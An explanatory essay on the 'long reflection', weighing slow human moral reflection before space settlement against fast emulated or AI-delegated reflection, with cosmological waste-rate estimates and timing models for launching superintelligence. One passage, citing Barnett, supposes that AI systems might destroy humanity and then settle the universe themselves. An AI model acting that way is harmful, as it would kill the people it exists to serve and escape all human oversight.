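# The cost of a long moral reflection compared with a fast simulated one

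## Two ways to reflect before settling the universe

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting centuries or far longer, in which a secure humanity would work out what is worth doing before taking irreversible steps, above all settling other galaxies. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord developed the idea at Oxford in the late 2010s, and its best-known account is in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival. Other proposals, here called "simulated reflection", would do the same thinking in much less calendar time by running computer simulations of people reflecting, predicting what such people would conclude, or giving the work to AI. A long wait leaves the universe's resources unused and allows more time for disasters, while a fast substitute may reach a worse answer.

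### Why anyone would wait

The case for waiting starts with the difficulty of reversing settlement. Ships bound for other galaxies would travel for millions of years under whatever instructions they carried at launch. If a civilization changed its mind a century after launching a ship at 99 percent of the speed of light, its radio message would take another 9,900 years to reach the ship, and the settlers or machines on board could ignore it. Writers on the subject use the term "lock-in" when a set of values, a regime or some other state of affairs becomes practically impossible to reverse. Values that spread with the first wave of settlement could hold across a large part of the universe for billions of years.

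If past societies had settled space, they would have spread practices that most people now reject. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay defending Ord's idea, argues that settlers who left a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, those who left sixty years ago would have taken segregation, and those who left today might take factory farming. Intelligence and moral seriousness offer little protection against such errors. In a January 2018 interview excerpted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who cared a great deal about ethics and was far ahead of his age on many issues, but still thought slavery was justified because it allowed some people to live well. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold views just as bad without noticing. People in earlier centuries also thought that moral progress had already removed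 the worst errors, so believing this today is weak evidence that it has.

A moral error can be serious without looking monstrous. *For A Deep Reflection* takes an example from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. Totalism ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed threshold from each person's welfare and adds up what remains. Suppose a trillion people each have a welfare of 1, and the threshold is 2. This population's value is plus one trillion under totalism and minus one trillion under the critical-level view. So if a civilization accepted totalism and filled galaxies with barely happy minds, but a critical-level view was correct, it would have done better to leave the galaxies empty.

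Someone who thinks morality has no objective basis can still expect careful thought to improve a decision of this size, so the argument does not depend on objective moral truths. MacAskill is sympathetic to the view that such truths exist, and hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on them. If they failed to converge, MacAskill would grow more doubtful that a correct answer exists, and would look for a compromise that gave part of the universe to art and ordinary human flourishing and another part to pure bliss.

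### The slow route

Ord's *The Precipice* proposes a strategy for humanity, reproduced in *What is existential security?*, with three phases: reaching existential security, the Long Reflection, and achieving our potential. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential through extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or a dystopia that no one can escape. Existential security is a state in which the total risk of such a catastrophe over all future time is low. It comes first because a civilization that may destroy itself within a century cannot count on surviving long enough for ten centuries of moral reflection.

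Critics doubt that the phases can be separated so neatly. The Effective Altruism Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* summarizes their complaint that humanity could hardly remove nearly all existential risk without making large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions the reflection is supposed to inform. Worldwide preventive policing, for example, might stop a terrorist from releasing an engineered plague, but it might also stifle the free debate that a reflection needs. The objection has force against a strict sequence, but less against a looser version in which people take the irreversible steps needed for survival and postpone the rest.

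The EA Forum Wiki lists several proposals for the length of the period, which differ by a factor of thousands. Ord wrote of "centuries (or more)". Hilary Greaves and colleagues suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years in the 2019 research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In 2019, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI safety, mentioned thousands or millions of years. MacAskill suggested perhaps a million years on a podcast in September 2018.

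MacAskill's figures are best read as estimates of how long humanity could spend on reflection, not as forecasts of how long moral philosophy takes. In the January 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or 100 trillion person-years of thought, and compared this with an individual's reflection before choosing a career. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, 10,000 years is the same fraction of that time as 48 minutes is of an 80,000-hour working life. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that a person should spend at least 0.1 percent of the whole time on the choice, which for humanity would be at least a million years.

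How people would spend this time is less clear. MacAskill wants society to commit only to changes that look good on almost any moral view, such as higher intelligence, better knowledge of the world and a greater capacity for empathy, and to keep everything else open, including the method of moral inquiry. He also floated the shortcut of giving each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade. He thought this would probably turn out fairly well, but that if some moral view is correct, many of the owners might miss it.

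### The fast routes

Most of the fast alternatives draw on a strategy called indirect normativity, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in *Superintelligence* (2014). The designer specifies a process for finding the right values, rather than writing those values into an AI directly, and the AI acts on whatever the process yields. This keeps the designer's present moral mistakes out of the result to the extent that the process would correct them, but mistakes in the process itself carry over into the result.

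The best-known example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, proposed in 2004. Under CEV, an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with a man who asks for box A because he wrongly believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who understood what he wanted would give him box B. Extrapolation would correct for mistakes about ethics in the same way. "Coherent" means that the AI would act only where different people's extrapolated wishes agree.

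CEV leaves open how a machine would find out what people would conclude. One way is whole brain emulation, which means running a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. Technicians would scan the brain at very fine resolution, software would turn the scan into a model of the neurons and their connections, and a computer would run the model. Because it runs on a computer, an emulation could think faster than the original brain. The speedup is the number of years of subjective thinking per calendar year. A debate of 10,000 subjective years would take ten calendar years with a speedup of 1,000, and less than four days with a speedup of a million.

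In a comment on *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred 2024), Lukas Gloor, who writes on metaethics, described how one person might carry out such a reflection. The person works in a pleasant retreat with a superintelligent adviser and can set up experiments on emulated copies of their own brain. One copy might read the philosopher Peter Singer early in life and another late, to see whether the order changes what they come to value. Other copies might live as someone of a different sex or from a poorer family. The copies write up what they have learned, and at the end the person gives the adviser a precise statement of values. In this version, someone actually lives through the years of thinking.

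An AI with a good enough understanding of human minds might predict where a long debate would end without anyone having to live through it, much as an astronomer can calculate an eclipse that is centuries away. In 2012, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked out a formal version of indirect normativity along these lines. It mathematically defines a hypothetical person who reflects in a virtual environment, with enormous computing power and as much time as needed, and finally writes down a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Running this definition would take far too much computation, so the AI instead acts on its best estimate of the output. Predicting the result of a million years of reflection therefore need not take longer than predicting the result of a century, though the estimate may well be worse. The line between prediction and emulation is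 also blurry, because a prediction that models people in enough detail may amount to running them.

Under delegation, AI systems do the moral philosophy themselves instead of imitating particular people. This could be very quick. *For A Deep Reflection* estimates that AI-assisted reflection might at some point make more progress in a few years than unaided humans would in 1,000. Aldred reported in 2024 that participants in unpublished discussions took seriously a reflection lasting only weeks, with many very fast AIs doing most of the thinking. These are guesses about speed, and they assume that the thinking is good. In the 2018 podcast, MacAskill said that telling obedient AIs to figure out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". MacAskill preferred that AIs supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people make the judgments. Authority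 might pass to the AIs gradually, over a very long time.

### Whether superintelligence comes first

Superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could make a slow reflection look pointless. A reader raised this with Ord in March 2020, when Gertler (2020), in *AMA*, invited questions for Ord to answer on video. The reader argued that once humans had built an AI that shared their values, they would have little need to reflect for themselves, and the AI could speed up whatever reflection remained, so the reflection would not be long. On this reasoning, most of the thinking about values would have to come before the AI. The reader had found nothing in *The Precipice* to explain how a long reflection and an aligned superintelligence fit together.

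The difficulty remains in MacAskill's early descriptions. In the January 2018 interview, he described a reflecting civilization with vast intelligence and far more technological power than the present one. In the September podcast, the host described humanity solving the problem of controlling AI on the way to superintelligence and reflecting afterwards, and MacAskill agreed that "the million years of philosophy" came next.

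Ord gave a different order in 2026. Dai (2026) argued in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, posted on 24 July, that humans are too flawed in their moral and strategic thinking to build extremely powerful technologies yet, and that more time to think would not be enough to fix them. Ord replied in the comments within a month, and Dai asked whether the long reflection was meant to come before superintelligence, after it, or either. Ord answered that it was meant to come before, and that MacAskill had probably seen it the same way. This is hard to reconcile with the September podcast, so the two founders of the idea may have understood it somewhat differently from the start.

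Ord's reason is that humanity does not have to risk building superintelligence. In a well-managed world, people would develop narrower and safer aids to thought, like Wikipedia, theorem provers and mathematical software. They would put off any technology that might cause an existential catastrophe until they knew that its risk was low, had found a low-risk version, or had concluded that the risk was unavoidable. Ord would delay only radical steps, such as superintelligence or the spread of humanity through the galaxy, and he rejects the reading in Hanson's *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021) that all new technology would have to stop.

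Ord would ideally give the process thousands of years, and at most millions. Ord is optimistic because philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have brought large moral improvements over the past three thousand years, often in hard conditions and with few people free to think about moral questions. Ord expects humanity to succeed if it removes the traps in which it could get stuck and then allows enough time, but is wary of giving the process a formal structure, because a fixed procedure could itself become a trap. Dai is less confident that security can come first, and thinks humanity can become secure only after it has largely corrected itself, since until then it might lock in a mistake or stop too early out of overconfidence.

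The disagreement over order affects how risky a fast reflection is. If the quick methods require superintelligence, using them means first accepting a transition risk, a one-off danger that comes with taking a step and does not grow with time. The slow route postpones that danger and perhaps avoids it, but runs other risks every year in the meantime.

Comparing the two routes requires four quantities. The waste rate, *w*, is the fraction of all attainable future value lost with each year of delay because the universe's resources go unused. Bostrom called the total loss astronomical waste. The background hazard, *h*, is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe while a civilization waits. The time saved is how many calendar years sooner the fast reflection finishes. The shortcut error is the expected share of value lost because the fast reflection reaches a worse conclusion than the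 slow one. When *w* and *h* are small, each year saved is worth roughly *w* + *h* of the future. The shortcut error is subtracted from the total gain over all the years saved.

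## How much value a year of delay costs

The waste rate *w* depends on how much value a settled universe could hold and how quickly its resources disappear while nobody uses them. The best-known estimate of the loss, in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), counts the enormous number of people who could be living now if humanity had already settled the nearby galaxies. As a share of everything the future could contain, though, the yearly loss is probably only around one part in a few billion.

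### Bostrom's count of lost lives

Bostrom's calculation covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, and starts from about 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilization could build a planet-sized computer at each star, powered by that star. Bostrom borrowed an estimate that each computer would perform 10⁴² operations per second, for a total of 10⁵⁵. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating its surroundings adds little. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ simulated people alive at once.

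If 10³⁸ people could be alive at a time, each living for a century, then every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century lasts about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

Some readers will doubt that a simulated brain is a person, so Bostrom also gives a figure for biological people alone. If an average star could support ten billion of them, the supercluster would hold 10²³, and each second of delay would still lose more than 10¹³ potential lives, over a thousand times the present population of the Earth. The astronomer Milan Ćirković's earlier estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, was much higher than either. Bostrom thought it unsuitable as a lower bound because it assumed that a civilization could use all the order that the universe loses as its entropy rises, and no known technology comes close.

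These are losses of value only if the lives would be worth living, each one adds to total value, and later lives count as much as earlier ones. Under moral views that discount the future or prioritize people who already exist, delay loses a different amount of value.

### Why the fraction matters

Delay looks less serious when the number of lives lost per second is compared with the size of the whole future, because the same assumptions make both enormous. Suppose the supercluster could support 10³⁸ people at a time for ten billion years. If each person lived for a century, the total would be 10⁴⁶ lives. A year's delay would forgo 10³⁶ of them, or one in ten billion. A one-in-ten-billion chance of losing the entire future would mean the same expected loss. If only biological people count, both totals fall by a factor of 10¹⁵ and the ratio stays the same.

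The absolute number matters to someone choosing between settling space a second sooner and, say, funding a hospital, because the hospital's benefits do not grow with the size of the universe. But the size of the future cancels out when comparing a slow reflection with a fast one, because delay, catastrophe and moral error each remove a share of that same future.

Bostrom similarly concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The paper omits the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let *Y* be the number of years for which the resources would stay usable. Settling *d* years late loses the fraction *d*/*Y* of the future, and lowering the risk by one percentage point gains 0.01 of it, so the two balance when *d* = 0.01*Y*. Bostrom notes that galaxies last for billions of years. If *Y* is one billion, *d* is 10 million years,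 and a larger *Y* justifies a longer delay, which explains the word "over". The implied waste rate is therefore at most 0.01 divided by 10 million, or 10⁻⁹ per year.

Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians should prioritize reducing existential risk above all else. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes the conclusion and argues that many other ways of improving the long-term future have comparable value. The trade-off is the same whichever view is right. At a waste rate of 10⁻⁹, a year of delay makes up for the value it loses if it adds one part in a billion to the expected value of the future, whether by preventing extinction or by giving the survivors better values.

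### An argument from the age of the universe

In *Astronomical waste*, Christiano (2013) arrived at a rate ten times lower with almost no physics. The universe is roughly 10 billion years old (13.8 billion), so we should not expect natural processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its value each year. If the rate were one part in a million, either the universe's value would have shrunk by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ over ten billion years, or the decay would have begun only recently, which would be a coincidence. A rate of about one part in 10 billion requires neither an enormous past loss nor a recent start.

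This estimate is a prior, and several kinds of evidence could overturn it. Astronomers might find a destructive process that started late. The accelerating expansion of the universe is one candidate. The expansion slowed for roughly the first 7.5 billion years and has been speeding up since, which nobody could have predicted from the universe's age, though its effects happen to be slow. A process that leaves no witnesses is harder to rule out. If something prevented or destroyed life wherever it arrived, all observers would live in places it had not yet reached, so its absence around the Earth for ten billion years would be weak evidence that it was rare. Expanding alien civilizations might be like this. The argument also doesn't cover disasters that a civilization brings on itself.

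The EA Forum Wiki's article on astronomical waste reports that the prior fits what astronomers know about the universe's finite lifetime, its expansion and the burning of its stars. The article gives no separate rates for these, but they can be estimated from published figures.

### Galaxies passing out of reach

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so a ship or radio signal that leaves Earth today can reach only galaxies within a certain distance, however long it travels. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) proposed calling this region the affectable universe. Measured by today's distances, it has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those astronomers can currently observe.

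The radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost is three times 1/16.5 billion, or about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, which amounts to about three galaxies a year. Longer delays have the following effects:

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
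| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 galaxies of the Local Group |

The Local Group stays within reach because gravity holds it together against the expansion of the universe. The percentage of reachable matter lost to a delay barely depends on the speed of the ships, as long as they travel at 2 percent of the speed of light or more. Ships with a top speed of 10 percent of light speed can reach only a thousandth as much matter as ships near light speed, but a delay removes about the same proportion of it.

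The galaxies that become unreachable in a given year are at the edge of the affectable region, where even light would need an unlimited time to arrive. Light could reach 99 percent of the affectable galaxies within 100 billion years. By the time a ship reached the remaining 1 percent, many of today's stars would have burnt out, so a simple count of galaxies probably overstates the loss a little.

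Ord sees no great need to rush. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch by one part in 5 billion, or improves what the civilization does in each galaxy by the same proportion. *The Precipice* uses this figure to argue against "a grand strategy of haste". In the 2021 paper, Ord thought that even tens of millions of years might not matter much. Ord's 2026 comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* are slightly more cautious and set the limit at millions of years, when humanity would start to lose appreciable fractions of the future. What counts as appreciable is partly subjective, since a delay of five million years would lose about 0.1 percent and one of 50 million would lose 1 percent. The shorter proposals for a long reflection would lose far less, about 0.00002 percent for a thousand years and 0.0002 percent for ten thousand.

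All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density as space expands. In 2021 the measurements fitted that assumption to within about 10 percent, which left room for other models. If the density falls slowly, the expansion will still accelerate and the results will be similar. If it falls fast enough, the acceleration will stop and no galaxy will pass permanently out of reach. If the density grows, the expansion will eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms, which cosmologists call the Big Rip. A civilization would then have a fixed deadline, and the waste rate would depend on how much time remained.

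### Stars burning in the meantime

Bostrom's paper opens with suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms". For a civilization that could use only starlight, this wasted light would be more than half as large a loss as the one from receding galaxies. A star like the Sun shines for around ten billion years, so each year it emits about 10⁻¹⁰ of its lifetime light. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so they emit a much smaller fraction each year.

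But starlight is only a small part of the energy a star could supply. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate that a typical star turns only about 0.07 percent of its mass into light over its whole life. Ord points out that matter spiralling into a black hole gives up 5.7 percent of its mass as light, around 80 times as much. For a civilization that could harness this, the starlight lost each year before it arrived would be only about 10⁻¹² of the usable energy. Sandberg and colleagues also consider losses from matter collapsing into black holes and gas blowing out of galaxies. For large galaxies these losses seem to be a few percent at most over ten billion years, or a few parts in a trillion per year.

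Rates this small can be added together because the overlap between them is negligible. If starlight is the only usable energy, the total waste rate is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year. If a civilization can use the matter itself, the total is about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year. A fixed end date some trillions of years away would add at most 10⁻¹². The table compares these totals with the earlier estimates and converts each into the delay that would cancel out a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk.

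| Basis of the estimate | Waste rate per year | Delay worth one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's exchange rate | at most 10⁻⁹ | at least 10 million years |
| Christiano's prior | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 100 million years |
| Physical losses, matter usable as fuel | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 53 million years |
| Physical losses, starlight only | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 36 million years |

The physical estimates are two to three times Christiano's figure. This is close agreement, given that his argument uses only the age of the universe.

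### Rival civilizations

The figures so far assume that no other civilization is competing for the galaxies. Bostrom limited the calculation to one supercluster and noted that in a larger region it would be harder to be sure that no other civilization would get there first. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) modeled such competitors, which they call "grabby", in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. A grabby civilization expands in all directions at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and stops only when it meets another one.

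In the model, life must pass through several very unlikely steps to reach humanity's level. If there are *n* steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* rises as *t*ⁿ. Hanson and colleagues estimate *n* from the history of the Earth, where life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the planet became habitable and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left. Their middle estimate is six, so doubling the available time multiplies the chance by 64. Most stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so nearly all advanced life should appear in the distant future and humanity looks strangely early. They explain this by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so a species that finds itself in empty space must have evolved before then.

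The model is fitted to data by treating the present date as a typical birth date for a grabby civilization. Such civilizations are also inferred to expand very fast, because slow ones would appear in the sky as large altered regions, and we see none. On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

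A rough calculation that ignores the expansion of space gives the waste rate from the meeting time. Suppose two civilizations approach each other at the same speed. If one starts a year late, the other advances during that year, and they meet half a year's travel closer to the latecomer's home. A civilization that would have expanded for *m* years before meeting its neighbours loses 1/(2*m*) of its radius, and three times as much, 3/(2*m*), of its volume. With *m* between 200 million and 2 billion years, the waste rate is between 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 7.5 × 10⁻⁹, or roughly four to forty times the rate in an empty universe. Humanity would lose between 0.075 and 0.75 percent of its territory by waiting a million years, and less than 0.01 percent by waiting ten thousand.

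The model is speculative. The puzzle it solves would disappear if planets around small, long-lived stars could not support advanced life. Hanson and colleagues reply that these planets would be ruled out only if advanced life had to follow a path much like the Earth's, which is a strong assumption. The inferred speed also depends on aliens being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions this because expansion by machines might produce very little light or heat. A survey using data from the WISE infrared telescope found no obvious galaxies glowing with a civilization's waste heat, but it could have missed one that gave off little heat.

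Ord gives two further reasons not to assume that no other civilization is expanding just because we see none. A civilization expanding at half the speed of light would be halfway to Earth by the time astronomers could first see it, and a faster one would give even less warning. A patient civilization could also hide by delaying conspicuous activity in each galaxy until light from that activity could no longer alert anyone outside the civilization's future borders.

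Even someone who finds the grabby model convincing should not simply adopt its higher waste rate. In a crowded universe, a year's delay loses a larger share of a much smaller territory. With 30 million galaxies at stake and a rate of 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the yearly loss is about 0.02 of a galaxy, compared with about three in an empty universe. If someone is 99 percent sure that the universe is crowded in this way and wants to maximize the expected number of galaxies settled, the remaining 1 percent still accounts for most of the galaxies at stake, and the combined waste rate is only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The higher rates matter more to someone who cares about the proportion of available galaxies that humanity gets.

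A galaxy claimed by aliens may also not be wasted. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* discusses the "Civ-Saturation Hypothesis", the idea that other civilizations would eventually take most of the resources that humanity failed to claim. If they used those resources about as well as humans would, a late start would lose little. *What Is At Stake?*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes this as somewhat comforting, since an astronomical amount of value depends on what humanity does, but not all of it, and there may be a billion years to prepare for contact. A moral error would still affect the galaxies that humanity holds, so the case for a longer reflection is stronger if aliens are likely to use their territory well.

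### Computing in a colder universe

A civilization might even gain by leaving its resources unused for a very long time. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer, and propose it as a reason nobody has seen aliens. They rely on Landauer's principle, a result in physics that erasing one bit of information uses at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is a constant. A computer can avoid most erasures by running its operations reversibly, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors.

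Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps space at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. As the universe expands, this temperature will fall towards a floor of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, reaching it in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule of energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. By this reckoning, the mass of the Earth, if saved until then, could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe today. Quantum effects would make such temperatures hard to exploit. Sandberg and colleagues think a more realistic system would run at around 10⁻⁸ degrees, which would still allow a few hundred million times as many erasures per joule as today.

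Postponing settlement would still lose value, because the strategy is to expand first, gather matter and then wait. When a galaxy passes out of reach, a civilization also loses the computing it could have done there later. The multiplier therefore raises the value lost to delay and the total value of the future by the same factor, so the waste rate does not change.

The waste rate could fall well below 10⁻¹⁰ if value depended on keeping the civilization connected, for example because what mattered was knowledge that everyone shared. Clusters of galaxies will lose contact with one another in about 150 billion years, long before the coldest period. If most of the valuable computing happens after they lose contact, distant galaxies can contribute almost nothing to a shared project. The galaxies that mattered would then be those in the same cluster, which gravity keeps from receding.

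Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the thermodynamic argument for waiting. They argue that erasing bits uses up negentropy, which is the gap between a system's actual disorder and the maximum it could have. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the disorder from erased bits must go into the background radiation, but the universe today is full of matter that could absorb it instead. A heat engine running between two bodies at different temperatures can power the erasures and deposit the disorder in the colder body, until the temperatures are equal. This process doesn't involve the background radiation, so the civilization gains nothing by waiting for it to cool.

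Bennett and colleagues accept that waiting could eventually pay off, once a civilization controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every such imbalance within it. They also concede that a more realistic model of the universe might change the answer at that stage. Their objection looks decisive for the present universe, because the original argument relies on an assumption that does not hold for today's stars and planets. Sandberg confirmed to them that their summary of the argument was fair.

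On their account, the cooling of the universe gives a civilization an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible. Even cold, inert matter would be useful, because the civilization could build containers from it to hold background radiation and so absorb more disorder. The two papers disagree about when to spend the energy, but both describe a civilization that collects it early. On either view, a long reflection that postpones settlement loses about three galaxies a year.

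## Moral views on which delay costs more

The low waste rate depends on the premises that value adds up across people and that a good counts the same whenever it occurs. Total utilitarians accept both. If someone rejects either, a year of delay may waste millions of times more value by their lights, or almost none.

### People who die while waiting

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom considers a utilitarian version that counts people alive now and those who will exist whatever we decide. On this version, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, and people who never come to exist lose nothing.

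How much speed matters depends on whether anyone now alive could survive long enough to benefit from settling space. If nobody could, extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each living person. Bostrom put that loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not override everything else. But forecasters have a poor record with technology, and he thought it unwise to put the chance of long survival below 1 percent. A cure for ageing might let some people live for billions of subjective years. Someone who died of old age during a pause would then lose as much as someone who died in a catastrophe, so speed has to be weighed against safety.

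About 170,000 people die each day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That makes 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the eight billion now alive. The paper supposes that a cure for ageing would give everyone the death risk of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400 a year. Applied to the people alive when a pause begins, these rates give the following losses:

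| Length of pause | Die before it ends, ageing uncured | Die before it ends, ageing cured |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 4.8 million (0.06%) | 0.4 million (0.005%) |
| 10 years | 620 million (8%) | 57 million (0.7%) |
| 100 years | nearly all | 550 million (7%) |
| 1,000 years | all | 4.1 billion (51%) |

At today's rate, 6.2 billion people would die during a 100-year pause and 62 billion during a 1,000-year one. But most of the 62 billion are not yet born, and this view gives them almost no weight in the decision to begin the pause. Bostrom notes that a large policy change alters which sperm fertilize which eggs, so almost nobody born long afterwards would have existed without it. Skipping the pause would not have lengthened their lives, because other people would have lived instead. For people alive today, a 100-year pause is nearly as bad as a 1,000-year one, since almost none of them would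 live to see the end of either.

People born during the pause could still object to its continuing. In year 300, everyone alive could hope for a far longer life if the reflection ended then, just as people can today. Without a cure for ageing, a thousand-year reflection would span more than a dozen successive lifetimes, and the people living in each would make the same sacrifice.

With a cure, the pause might not cause any extra deaths. If the risk of death were the same before and after settlement, the four billion people in the last row would die at the same age either way. They would lose only whatever settlement added to their lives, which might include safer forms of existence, such as emulations with backup copies.

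Present people would therefore lose out mainly because medicine is delayed. Ord's version of the long reflection holds back only radical technologies, so researchers could keep looking for a cure for ageing. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, doubts that narrow tools would be enough. In a reply below the essay, Barnett predicts that medical AI alone would not reverse ageing, because new treatments also depend on manufacturing, distribution and other industries that general-purpose AI agents would have to speed up. If so, banning such agents would delay the cure by decades, and most people now alive might die before it arrived. But ordinary medicine would very likely make some progress against ageing within a thousand years, so the first few generations would probably lose the most.

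### Bostrom's calculation for present people

Bostrom (2026) considers when people now alive should want someone to launch superintelligence, if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives. The simplest model compares launching now with never launching. In it, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if they survive the launch. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means when *x* is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33 percent.

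A launch can also wait while researchers make it safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before launch and *m*₁ the risk afterwards. Let *p*₀ be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and suppose this chance shrinks at a continuous rate *r*. The delay that maximizes expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

and if the result is negative, the best time is now. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. With an initial risk of 50 percent, it is 9.4 years. Waits of several decades appear only when the risk is extreme and safety improves slowly. The longest in the basic model is 58 years, for a 99 percent risk that falls by 0.1 percent a year.

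The short delays in this model depend heavily on how it treats mortality. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, which implies 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people die old, so fewer would die during a short wait than a constant rate suggests. With the actual rate of 0.8 percent, the eight-month delay becomes about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it suggests that present people should often want to wait years in cases where the model gives a delay of months.

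Later models in the paper include a burst of safety progress once researchers have a finished system to study. The best choice in these models is usually a pause of months or a few years at that point, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the delay, because the old and sick have the least time to wait. Curing ageing first lengthens it, but the longest pause in the scenarios is still 43 years, again for a 99 percent initial risk.

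Waiting is worthwhile in these models because it makes everyone less likely to die. A long debate about population ethics would do much less for present people, since most of the people it might benefit do not exist yet. A view that justifies a few years or decades of delay for safety should therefore justify less for moral philosophy. It can still justify a very fast reflection. A four-week delay would deprive 0.06 percent of the people now alive of their chance of a long life, but someone who expected to live for 1,400 years could easily gain more than that from better ideas about how to spend those years.

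### Replies to the 2026 paper

Most of the criticism concerned the choice of moral view. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected to combining a person-affecting view with a crude measure of welfare that ignores people's wishes for their children and for humanity. Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that the paper works out one element of a more complex ethics, like one caucus in a "moral parliament". The paper also says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

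Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, argues in *Full speed ahead!* that few people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom's paper does not discuss. Häggström is guessing about public opinion, and a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cited some evidence against him, a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms.

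These preferences affect how much reflection a person-affecting view can justify. If people alive today want humanity to use the galaxies well, a moral error in how the galaxies are used goes against what they want, even if it happens long after they die. This gives them a reason to accept some delay, though the models cannot show how many years of their own lives they would give up to avoid such an error.

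Barnett also concentrates on people alive today, but mainly because he thinks nobody can predict the very long run. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 or 30 years, so he sees no credible way to predict the effects of an AI policy over billions of years. He adds that if AI systems destroyed humanity, it would be a terrible disaster for eight billion people, but the systems might go on to settle the universe themselves.

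The remaining comparison is between the lives a delay might save and the lives faster medicine might save. Barnett would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a decade's delay to reduce it by one. If only deaths among present people count, the break-even point is a reduction of about 0.8 percentage points per year of delay, because Bostrom's daily figure implies about 62 million deaths a year, or 0.8 percent of eight billion people. Both of Barnett's judgments fit that figure. His estimate that nearly a billion people would die in a decade is too high, since the same daily figure implies about 620 million.

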